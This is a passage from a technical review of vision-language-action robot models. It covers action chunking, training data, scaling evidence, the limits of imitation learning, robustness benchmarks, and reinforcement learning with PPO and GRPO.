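The experiments give less support to stopping the gradients alone. When Driess and colleagues let the gradients through but kept the web data, the model also followed instructions well on some tasks. Stopping the gradients mattered most in the drawer test and when there was no web data. In a separate test on a robot from the DROID project, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. The insulated model still ignored some instructions.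 Driess and colleagues suspect that the objects in a scene often predict the task in the training data, so the model can infer the task without using the instruction.

Nvidia had a different experience with GR00T N1.5, which kept its VLM frozen throughout. The company reports that instruction following on a humanoid rose from 46.6% to 93.3%. N1.5 also used a newer VLM and changed the training objective and data, so freezing may not have caused the improvement. N1.6 then unfroze the top four layers of another VLM. Whether a frozen VLM is good enough probably depends on what it learned beforehand.

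Stopping the gradients may be necessary only at the start of training. *SimVLA* (2026), a model that learns to control mobile robots from simulated data, stops them during pre-training and lets them through afterwards, when the action expert's weights are no longer random.

### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

A model that generates actions in chunks still needs time to compute each chunk. The published figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

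| Model | Reported computing time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 73 ms for 50 actions | RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card |
| GR00T N1 | 64 ms for 16 actions | L40, a data-centre card |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one arm in simulation | 110 ms for 8 actions | A100, a data-centre card |
| OpenVLA-OFT, two real arms | 321 ms for 25 actions | A100 |
| Gemini Robotics | about 250 ms for the whole loop | Google's cloud and a computer on the robot |

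If the robot waits for each new action chunk, it stops briefly between movements. These pauses slow the robot and change its motion, since the demonstrations contain no such stops. The model can avoid them by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the current chunk may pass a box on the left and the next one on the right. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains that switching from one valid plan to the other partway through produces a sudden jerk.

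Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, proposed *real-time chunking* to make the two plans fit together. It works with existing flow-matching and diffusion models and needs no retraining. The researchers tested it on π0.5, which outputs 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each. Computing a chunk and sending it over the network takes about 6 actions' worth of time, so the robot will carry out the next 6 actions of the old chunk whatever happens. The method treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part:

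- It holds the first 6 actions to their values in the old chunk.
- It pulls the next 19 towards the old chunk, less and less strongly, so that new camera images can change them.
- It generates the last 25 freely, because the old chunk does not reach that far.

At every flow-matching step, the software estimates the finished action chunk, compares it with the old one and adds a correction to the predicted direction. This raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. Network and image handling bring the total to 109 milliseconds for a fixed robot and 139 for a mobile one.

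The researchers ran 480 trials on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They also tested added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, which a larger model or a distant server might cause. Real-time chunking worked just as fast with these delays, while the version that waits became steadily slower. With them, averaging the old and new chunks shook the robot badly enough to trigger its safety stop. Without added delay, real-time chunking had the best average, but its lead was not statistically significant. It also needed fewer retries, and completed tasks sooner than the waiting version even after the researchers subtracted the pauses.

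Smooth movement does not by itself make the robot react sooner. In these trials the robot started a new chunk only every 25 actions, so it could be acting on images up to 0.6 seconds old. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, the method performed better when it computed new chunks more often.

### Architecture or training recipe

Many designs score well, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. Another model named SimVLA, released in February 2026 and unrelated to the one for mobile robots, combines a small VLM with a simple flow-matching head, about 0.5 billion parameters in all. Its developers standardised the training procedure, and Kadam and Parsa report that the model matched far larger ones. The developers argue that many gains credited to architecture are hard to separate from differences in the training recipe.

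Results on LIBERO fit this argument. VLA-0 outputs its actions as plain numbers, π0 generates them from noise and OpenVLA-OFT computes them directly, yet all three score between 94% and 97%. The benchmark may be too easy to tell them apart, and high scores on it can collapse after small changes to the scene. On other benchmarks, random variation also makes models hard to compare. *StarVLA* (2026), a toolkit for building VLAs from interchangeable parts, repeats every evaluation on the SimplerEnv simulator five times because single runs vary noticeably.

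The knowledge insulation experiments are better evidence that design matters, because Driess and colleagues retrained the competing designs on their own data and still found differences in training speed and instruction following. But they work for the company that developed the winning method, and the comparisons depend on its private data and robots.

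## Pre-training by imitation: the data and what it teaches

Most robot training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of collecting this data for LingBot-VLA, an open model from Robbyant. Operators control some robots with virtual-reality equipment and others by moving a second pair of arms, built like the robot's own, whose movements the robot copies.

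The recordings then need labels. For LingBot-VLA, annotators cut the recordings into single-action clips and removed the still frames at either end, and a large VLM wrote the instructions.

An hour of teleoperation data takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot, whereas most of the text for language models was already on the web. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, as Lee notes. At 30 to 60 FAST tokens a second, π0's 10,000 hours of robot data come to about one to two billion action tokens, less than 1% of GPT-3's total.

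Researchers first expanded their training data by pooling recordings. Open X-Embodiment combined data from 21 institutions in a standard format. According to Kadam and Parsa, it became a common training set for academic VLAs, including OpenVLA, while most companies train mainly on their own data. Robbyant has since tripled its dataset for LingBot-VLA 2.0, the model described in *From Foundation to Application* (2026).

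| Model or dataset | Reported training data |
|---|---|
| RT-1 | 130,000 demonstrations from one type of robot |
| Open X-Embodiment | over 1 million recordings from 22 types of robot |
| π0 | about 10,000 hours of robot data |
| LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 hours from 9 types of two-armed robot |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20,000 hours of first-person human video, plus robot data |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | about 50,000 hours from 20 robot configurations, plus 10,000 hours of human video |

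The rows are hard to compare because some developers count demonstrations and others count hours. Even the figures for one model vary depending on what the developer includes. For example, Nvidia also gives GR00T N1.7's training data as about 32,000 hours of demonstrations and human video plus 8,000 hours of simulation.

### One model for many robots

Robots differ in the number and arrangement of their joints. π0's two-armed robot takes 14 numbers per action, but the mobile robots in the π0.5 study need 18 or 19, because they also have a wheeled base and an adjustable torso.

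For π0.5, Black and colleagues pad every action with zeros to the length of the longest one, scale each dataset's values to a common range, and add a tag to the prompt that distinguishes joint targets from hand targets.

Padding makes the action vectors the same length, but the same position can still mean different things on different robots. The third number might move an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another, so the network has to infer from its inputs which robot it is controlling. Kadam and Parsa list several ways to help it. RDT-1B uses a unified action space in which each position has a fixed physical meaning. X-VLA adds a "soft prompt" for each data source, a set of numbers trained along with the network. Qwen-VLA identifies the robot to the network in words.

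Developers can also describe how the hand moves instead of how the joints move. A relative end-effector action gives the hand's next position and rotation relative to its current ones, such as 5 cm forward and 10 degrees to the left. The action means the same thing on a six-joint arm as on a seven-joint one, and each robot's software can work out the joint angles. Nvidia made relative actions the default for most robots in GR00T N1.6 and reports that they gave smoother and more accurate movement. Its *GR00T H N1.7* uses relative hand movements to train one model on seven surgical and industrial arms. One large source is capped at 20% of the training steps so that no single robot dominates.

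Skills can carry over between robots. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports a test of π0.7, a later model in the π series. The model folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot with 80% success, although Physical Intelligence had no folding data from that robot. The company says experienced operators do about as well when they first try the task on the robot.

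### What each source added to π0.5

Black and colleagues wanted π0.5 to work in unfamiliar homes, but they had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, made in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including recordings of fixed arms in many other homes, recordings of various robots doing tasks in laboratories (including Open X-Embodiment data), and web images paired with captions, questions and object locations.

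To measure what each data source contributed, the researchers retrained the model with one source left out at a time. They tested each retrained model in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed, with about ten attempts per task. It earned points for each step. In the drawer task, it got one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.

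A second test measured whether the robot followed instructions by having it pick out one named object from five. The correct object was always farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly at most about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence gives the percentages for familiar kinds of object.

| Source left out | Household tasks | Chose the right object, familiar kinds |
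|---|---|---|
| None | best or close to it | 86% |
| Web data | no significant difference | 86% |
| Laboratory data from other robots | significantly worse | 74% |
| Fixed arms in other homes | significantly worse | 66% |

Leaving out both kinds of data from other robots hurt performance on the household tasks even more. This is strong evidence for sharing data across robots, since no fixed arm in the removed recordings did exactly what the mobile robot had to do in the test rooms.

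Web data made a clear difference only for kinds of object missing from the robot data, such as funnels, pill bottles and safety goggles. Without web data, the model followed instructions about these objects significantly less well. RT-2's results showed the same pattern, with web knowledge helping in cases the robot data did not cover.

Another experiment complicates the finding on web data. Black and colleagues kept the part of π0.5 that generates movements and changed only the model that chose the subtasks. The robot did significantly worse on the household tasks when that model had no web data. Oddly, this hurt performance more than removing web data from the whole model did in the first test. That test had around 40 attempts per model, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

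The same experiment helps separate the value of training on subtask labels from the value of writing out a subtask before moving. The complete model did best, followed by a version that was trained on the labels but wrote no subtasks at run time. A version trained without the labels did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning to predict subtasks, even if the robot never uses the predictions. The sessions in which people steered the robot with spoken-style commands also mattered, although they made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for mobile robots.

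Performance also generally rose with the number of homes in the training data. The researchers trained models on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, while keeping the number of different training samples the same. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Without the other data sources, even a model trained on data from the test homes did much worse.

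Black and colleagues also tested π0.5 in three real homes, where it performed about as well as in the mock rooms. It could have trouble with an unfamiliar drawer handle, or open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away.

### Learning from human hands

People handle objects all day, and filming them requires no robot, so video could provide far more data than teleoperation. But most video does not record the actions in a form that a robot could copy. Some developers therefore train a model to infer a compact code for what changed between frames, and later train a small decoder to turn that code into robot actions. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) instead converts first-person video into questions and answers about objects, distances and actions, and uses them to train the VLM before training it on any robot data.

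In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated the human body as one more robot. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated a task. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and calculated how the palm moved relative to its current position, which gave actions in the same form as the robot's. How far a hand has opened around an object is hard to judge from video, so the model learned to use its gripper from robot data alone.

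The researchers collected 3 hours of human video for each of three tasks and 5 hours for a fourth. They mixed this video in equal parts with robot data from the most similar task and fine-tuned π0.5 on the mixture. In each test, only the human video covered the new home, objects or rule.

| What only the human video covered | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|
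| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the clearest case. The robot could already put eggs in cartons, but its own data had no examples of sorting them by colour, and without the human video it placed them at random.

These gains depended on earlier robot training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their data for the target robots. Adding human video did not help at 0% or 25%, but it helped significantly at 75% and above, and pre-training on other types of robot increased the gain further. Internal representations of human and robot data also overlapped more in the more broadly trained models. Human video may therefore extend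 robot data but not replace it, at least with this recipe.

Human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of new data from the target robot for egg sorting and the dresser task, but the robot's own data was clearly better for clearing the table. People recorded these videos for this purpose, repeating the right task with their hands in view, so the result does not establish that ordinary footage of people at home would work as well.

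### Evidence on scaling

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts how the loss falls as the data, the model or the computing power grows. Developers use it to plan a large training run before they pay for one. The nearest thing in robotics comes from human video. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video and measured how well they predicted hand movements in videos they had not seen. The lowest loss fitted a line of the form

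$$L(D) \approx a - b \log D$$

where $D$ is the number of hours and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same amount. The fit was nearly perfect ($R^2 = 0.9983$, where 1 is a perfect fit). *Motus2* (2026) found the same shape with stereo video at four sizes from 2,000 to 20,000 hours.

These regularities are real, but they cover a narrow range of data. The line cannot continue forever, because the loss would eventually become negative, and a twentyfold increase in data is too small to distinguish a straight line from many gentle curves. *λ0* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found a similar trend and calls its fitted lines merely descriptive. Evidence over a wider range may exist. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) cites a paper on Dyna-2 that claims, in its title, a scaling law at one million hours, but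 for world-action models, which predict future observations as well as actions.

The fitted curves also describe how well models predict human movement, which is different from whether a robot succeeds. *EgoScale* reports that its models with lower loss did better on real robots too, which makes the curve more useful. Nvidia goes further and advertises GR00T N1.7 as having the "first-ever dexterity scaling law".

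LingBot-VLA provides more direct evidence about success. Wu and colleagues pre-trained versions of it on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data and tested them on 25 real tasks. Both the success rate and the share of steps completed rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off. The three robot types they examined separately followed roughly the same trend. However, they did not fit a formula to the results that could predict performance at, say, 100,000 hours.

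The absolute numbers are also low. On the full set of 100 tasks, with up to 130 demonstrations per task for fine-tuning and 15 attempts per task on each robot, the models averaged:

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, with depth information | 16.9% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |

The same kinds of model score above 90% on LIBERO. LingBot-VLA's lead may be partly because its pre-training data included all four types of robot in the test. GR00T N1.6 matched π0.5 on only one of the four, the Galaxea R1 Pro, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of data from that robot in GR00T N1.6's pre-training.

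More data improves VLAs, and part of the improvement follows a smooth curve. But this evidence does not yet show a scaling law that predicts robot success as reliably as language-model scaling laws predict loss.

### Likeness to the demonstrator

Because the imitation loss does not depend on the outcome, it can penalise a model for doing better than the demonstrator. Suppose an operator reaches for a cup, misses, and picks it up on the second try. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the miss as well as the grasp. If the model instead outputs a direct grasp that would have worked the first time, its loss goes up.

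The loss also gives a 2 mm error the same weight wherever it happens. The error is harmless while the hand crosses an empty table, but at the rim of a drawer handle it can make the attempt fail. A model can therefore predict recorded actions more accurately on average without completing more tasks.

Developers account for success by choosing which demonstrations the model imitates. For each of their test tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations and kept the best 130, judged by completion, smoothness and whether the operator had followed the rules. For π0.5's second training stage, Black and colleagues kept only successful recordings below a certain length. Some newer models can also use failed attempts if a label marks their quality. Even after this selection, the model learns to copy whatever remains, including the operators' habits. Wu and colleagues told their operators to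 slow down whenever they touched an object, so a policy that imitates them well will slow down too, even where it could safely move faster.

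## Why imitation alone leaves robots unreliable

A policy can match its demonstrators closely in every recorded situation and still fail often when it controls a robot. The recordings cover the situations that skilled operators get into. When the policy is in control, its own actions determine what the cameras show next, so a small error can lead to a situation that no operator recorded.

### Compounding error

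Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Take a task of $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation from the expert's demonstrations. Each wrong action costs 1. Suppose the first one comes at step $t$. In the worst case it puts the robot somewhere unfamiliar and the policy gets every remaining step wrong too, at a cost of $T - t + 1$. The chance of a first error at any one step is roughly $\epsilon$, so the expected cost is at most about

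$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The formal bound is slightly looser. With $J$ for the expected total cost of an attempt and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

so a task twice as long can cost four times as much.

Now suppose that the expert also labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, and that $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate there. What matters then is how much extra a single wrong action costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If that is never more than $u$, the bound becomes

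$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon T$$

In the proof, the point where the expert takes over is moved one step earlier at a time. Each move changes the cost by at most $u\epsilon$ on average, so all $T$ moves change it by at most $uT\epsilon$. For a 100-step task and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the worst case is about 5 wrong steps without the extra labels, and 0.1 with them if $u$ is 1.

The labels help only when mistakes are recoverable. If the robot knocks a glass off the table, even the expert can't finish the task, so $u$ is as large as the rest of the task and the second bound is no better than the first.

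Both formulas give upper limits, and real robots usually do better. Ross and colleagues cite artificial problems in which the number of lost steps does grow with $T^2$, but a robot that misses a cup can often still see it and try again. If the demonstrations include recoveries, so that the robot typically loses 5 steps to a mistake instead of all the remaining ones, it loses about $5\epsilon T$ steps in total, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. This is one reason to keep some clumsy recordings in the pre-training data, as Black and colleagues did for π0.

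Action chunks help in a different way, by giving the model's errors fewer chances to affect its input. A minute of movement at 50 actions a second is 3,000 actions, but π0 computes a new chunk only every 25 actions, which leaves 120 chances instead of 3,000. The benefit is smaller than this 25-fold reduction, because a whole chunk is harder to get right than one action and the robot can't correct a bad chunk partway through.

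Long tasks are hard even if every stage starts from a familiar situation. If a task has ten stages and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it completes all ten only 60% of the time. At 99% per stage, it completes the task 90% of the time, and finishing 99% of tasks requires 99.9% per stage. These figures assume that the stages are independent and that the robot gets one try at each. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed stage once with the same odds, 95% per attempt gives 98% overall. Learning to recover can therefore help more than slightly improving the first attempt.

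### What demonstrations fail to teach

A policy can also learn to act on a misleading cue. Suppose operators usually hold the arm still for a moment before closing the gripper. A policy with access to past images can learn to close the gripper after a pause, whether or not there is a cup between the fingers. It would predict the recorded actions well but fail on the robot. Kadam and Parsa give this problem as one reason most VLAs use only the current images, along with the computation needed to process a long history.

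Demonstrations also limit performance, because an imitation policy can at best do as well as its data, according to *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Physical Intelligence's first model to learn from its own attempts. Keeping only the best recordings raises this limit a little, but it cannot easily produce a policy that moves faster than anyone can steer the robot. When operators do the same task in different ways, the policy has to reproduce them all, including the worse ones.

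Finally, developers usually leave failures out of the training data, since plain imitation would copy them. But the policy then never learns which actions lead to failure, and it gets little practice at recovering.

### LIBERO and its variations

LIBERO's simulated tasks are in four groups that test spatial layout, different objects, different goals and longer tasks. Scores are now close to the maximum. Kadam and Parsa list 97.9% for Qwen-VLA, about 98% for X-VLA and 98.6% for the small SimVLA. Kadam and Parsa conclude that LIBERO can no longer show what robot pre-training adds, since some of the best models had none.

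The standard test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of them at a time and tested ten models that already existed. Four of them show the pattern:

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA | π0 | π0 with FAST tokens | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 76.5 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 59.7 |
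| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

Changes to the camera and to the robot's starting pose hurt performance the most. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some of the camera changes are large. Some tests tilt the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, while others move it up to twice as far away or far around the scene. A person steering the robot through that camera would also need a moment to adjust to the larger changes.

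Only the overview camera moved in these tests, and a second camera on the wrist gave some protection. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of attempts after the overview camera moved. When the researchers blacked out the overview camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

Further tests suggest that the models often did not use the instruction, which makes the results for wording less reassuring than they look. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object tasks and clearly worse only on the long ones. When the researchers changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to go for the original object. In LIBERO's training data, the task can largely be inferred from the scene,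 so a policy can get a low imitation loss without using the instruction.

Position is another such cue. Several models, including π0, coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was moved. Kadam and Parsa report that on LIBERO-PRO, a separate set of changed scenes, small shifts in the objects' positions cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to 0%. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

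Real scenes usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, making 2,000 attempts per pair, and found that two changes together generally hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict.

Newer models are more robust, but to some changes more than others. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world-action model that succeeds in 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus tests, 2.1 points more than π0.5. It succeeds in 96.2% of the tests with a new starting pose, but only 60.9% of those with camera changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements in a frame of reference chosen from the current observation. Its success rate is 69.7% with camera changes, but 66.0% with new starting poses. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a high-level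 planner interprets the instruction before the action expert runs, and rewording the instruction does not lower the model's success rate. The rate falls to 67.3% with new object layouts and 9.8% with new camera positions.

Harder simulated benchmarks leave much more room for improvement. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests generalisation, precision, memory, long tasks and open-ended tasks, with 150 attempts per task. On its leaderboard of 4 August 2026, which *XPolicyLab* (2026) reproduces, the best policy completed 14.9% of attempts and π0.5 completed 6.9%.

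### Independent tests on real robots

Simulated failures may partly reflect flaws in the simulator, and developers' own robot tests usually cover few tasks in a few rooms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads evaluation across seven universities that each have the same type of DROID robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and instruction, then runs two policies in turn from matching starting conditions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then says which policy was better and scores each one's progress from 0 to 100.

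To turn these verdicts into a ranking, the researchers started from the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies rankings of chatbots. Each policy $A$ has an ability $\theta_A$, and

$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

They extended it to account for task difficulty, because we can't tell which of two policies is better when both fail at an impossible task.

In the first study, evaluators made 612 blind pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the method, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in all. The pairwise comparisons reproduced the ranking from all these attempts better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. The version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens was the strongest policy, and policies with simple binned actions did worse than those with better action representations. All seven policies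 came from the same two base models, so the results are better evidence about action formats than about VLAs in general.

The leaderboard has since grown. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a robotics researcher, found world-action models such as DreamZero near the top, along with Spirit, a VLA from a Chinese start-up. Spirit's position was based on few comparisons. Some teams that had volunteered as evaluators often didn't finish their assigned evaluations, and RoboArena now marks policies with too little data.

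Even the top-ranked policy may be unreliable. On Nvidia's simulated RoboLab benchmark, the FAST version of π0 completed between 6% and 23% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. Nvidia says that RoboLab scores correlate strongly with RoboArena's, but the correlation concerns the order of the policies, so success rates may differ on real robots.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in September and October 2026 in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories. Paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons of five VLAs and three general AI agents built on large language models, at 124 sites. None of the systems had been trained on the specific tasks. All struggled to complete tasks reliably, and the general agents did about as well as the VLAs.

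### Corrections from a person

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which gathers the labels that their better bound calls for:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

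In the early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that the robot does not spend its time in situations that only a poor policy would reach.

After a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, one of the policies provably has a cost that grows with $u\epsilon T$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, which can be higher than the error on clean demonstrations because the situations are more varied. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so the result is a good reason to try the method on VLAs but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

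DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In the Mario test the expert was a planning program, which can label any number of situations without human effort. For a robot, a person would have to look at recorded images and specify 14 joint positions for many moments in each second of the recording, without making the arm movement themselves.

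Human-gated DAgger avoids this. A person watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, steers it back to a good position and lets the policy continue. The recorded correction is an ordinary demonstration, except that it starts from a mistake the policy itself made. Amin and colleagues use these corrections alongside the robot's own attempts.

Such corrections supply the recoveries that the original demonstrations lack, and they focus human effort on the policy's weaknesses. But someone has to watch the robot throughout, and each useful correction takes more hours of watching as the policy improves. If the robot fails once in 100 attempts, a person watches about 99 good attempts for each correction. The data also covers only the problems the person notices in time. And because the policy is still imitating, corrections make it more reliable but not faster than the people who correct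 it.

### The case for more demonstrations

Imitation alone might still make a robot reliable, despite compounding error. For a task of fixed length, the worst-case cost is proportional to $\epsilon$, so a policy with a tenth of the error rate has a tenth of the worst-case cost. With enough varied demonstrations, few situations would be unfamiliar, and the robot might not need corrections or reinforcement learning.

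Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and continued training OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. RIPT-VLA, which had been trained with reinforcement learning in the original narrow scenes, scored almost the same on every type of change as OpenVLA-OFT did before the extra training. This suggests that the narrow training scenes caused much of the fragility, and that more practice in the same scenes does not fix it.

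π0.5 points the same way. It scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus in the comparison in *ΔWAM*, against 54% for π0 in Fei and colleagues' tests, and neither model used reinforcement learning. π0.5 differs from π0 in more than its data, and the two figures come from different papers. Still, the blog post on leaderboards credits the large amount of high-quality robot data behind π0.5 for keeping it near the top while newer models came and went.

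Fei and colleagues' new demonstrations contained the same kinds of change as the tests, so the results do not establish that the model can handle kinds of change absent from its training data. Even with these demonstrations, success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *ΔWAM* reached 96.2% on these tests after fine-tuning on only the official LIBERO demonstrations, so model design mattered far more than extra data here. This result supports imitation, but not the idea that more demonstrations are enough.

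A modest number of good demonstrations is not enough for hard tasks on real robots. In a second part of their study, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLAs on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, and average progress ranged from 13% to 23%.

Far larger datasets may do better, since LingBot-VLA improved steadily with up to 20,000 hours of data. But even its best version failed most of its test tasks, and the remaining errors may become harder to remove. Skilled operators rarely get into the situations where a policy fails, so another thousand hours of ordinary demonstrations may contain few of them. The robot's own attempts produce these situations without anyone having to predict them.

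## Reinforcement learning in simulators and in learned world models

Reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts by the robot, and someone or something has to judge each one. A simulator makes both easier. It can run many copies of a scene in parallel and reset every object instantly. It also tracks where every object is, so a short program can check whether, for example, a can ended up in a basket. Training in a simulator is therefore the closest robot equivalent of training a language model on arithmetic problems with known answers.

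In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took their training recipe from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, and built their system on software for training language models. They note that, unlike a language model, which can write a whole answer without interruption, a VLA must wait after each action chunk for the simulator to compute the result and render new images.

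### Making successful actions more likely

The basic method is the *policy gradient*. The policy attempts the task, drawing its actions at random according to its own probabilities. Training then changes the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward $\bar{R}$:

$$\nabla_\theta \bar{R}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{adv}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

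Here $\text{adv}_t$ is the advantage of the action at step $t$, and the logarithm is the same as in the imitation loss. Training makes an action with a positive advantage more likely, as if it were a demonstration, and makes an action with a negative advantage less likely. If every action in a successful attempt had an advantage of 1 and every action in a failed attempt had an advantage of 0, the policy would just imitate its own successes.

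Rollouts take time, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and a large change based on old data can ruin it. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm for language models too, limits the change. It compares the new and old probabilities of each action,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

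and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\text{adv}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,\text{adv}_t\big)\Big]$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Suppose $c$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose a certain action 10% of the time. If the action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 8%. The next batch starts from the updated policy, so the probability can still change a lot over many batches.

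PPO usually gets its advantages from a value function, which for a VLA can mean training a second network about as large as the policy. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does without one. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task from the same starting position, and each attempt's reward $R_i$ is compared with the rest of the group:

$$\text{adv}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

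Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 succeeds, that success has a larger advantage, +2.65. If all 8 fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so it does not solve the credit assignment problem. A neat grasp in a failed attempt becomes less likely, along with the actions that caused the failure. Such errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, because attempts with neat grasps succeed more often than attempts with clumsy ones.

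### Starting from some success

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For groups of 8, this gives:

| Success rate of the policy | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with something to learn from | 0% | 8% | 34% | 83% | 99% | 8% |

Li and colleagues discard groups in which the attempts all succeed or all fail, and keep sampling until they have a full batch of groups with both outcomes. This keeps the updates steady, but at a 1% success rate more than nine in ten simulated groups are discarded, and at 0% more sampling doesn't help because every attempt fails.

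One experiment tested how the number of demonstrations used in training before reinforcement learning affects the result. It trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT on different numbers of demonstrations, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The five test tasks came from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots with varied lighting, clutter and backgrounds.

| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
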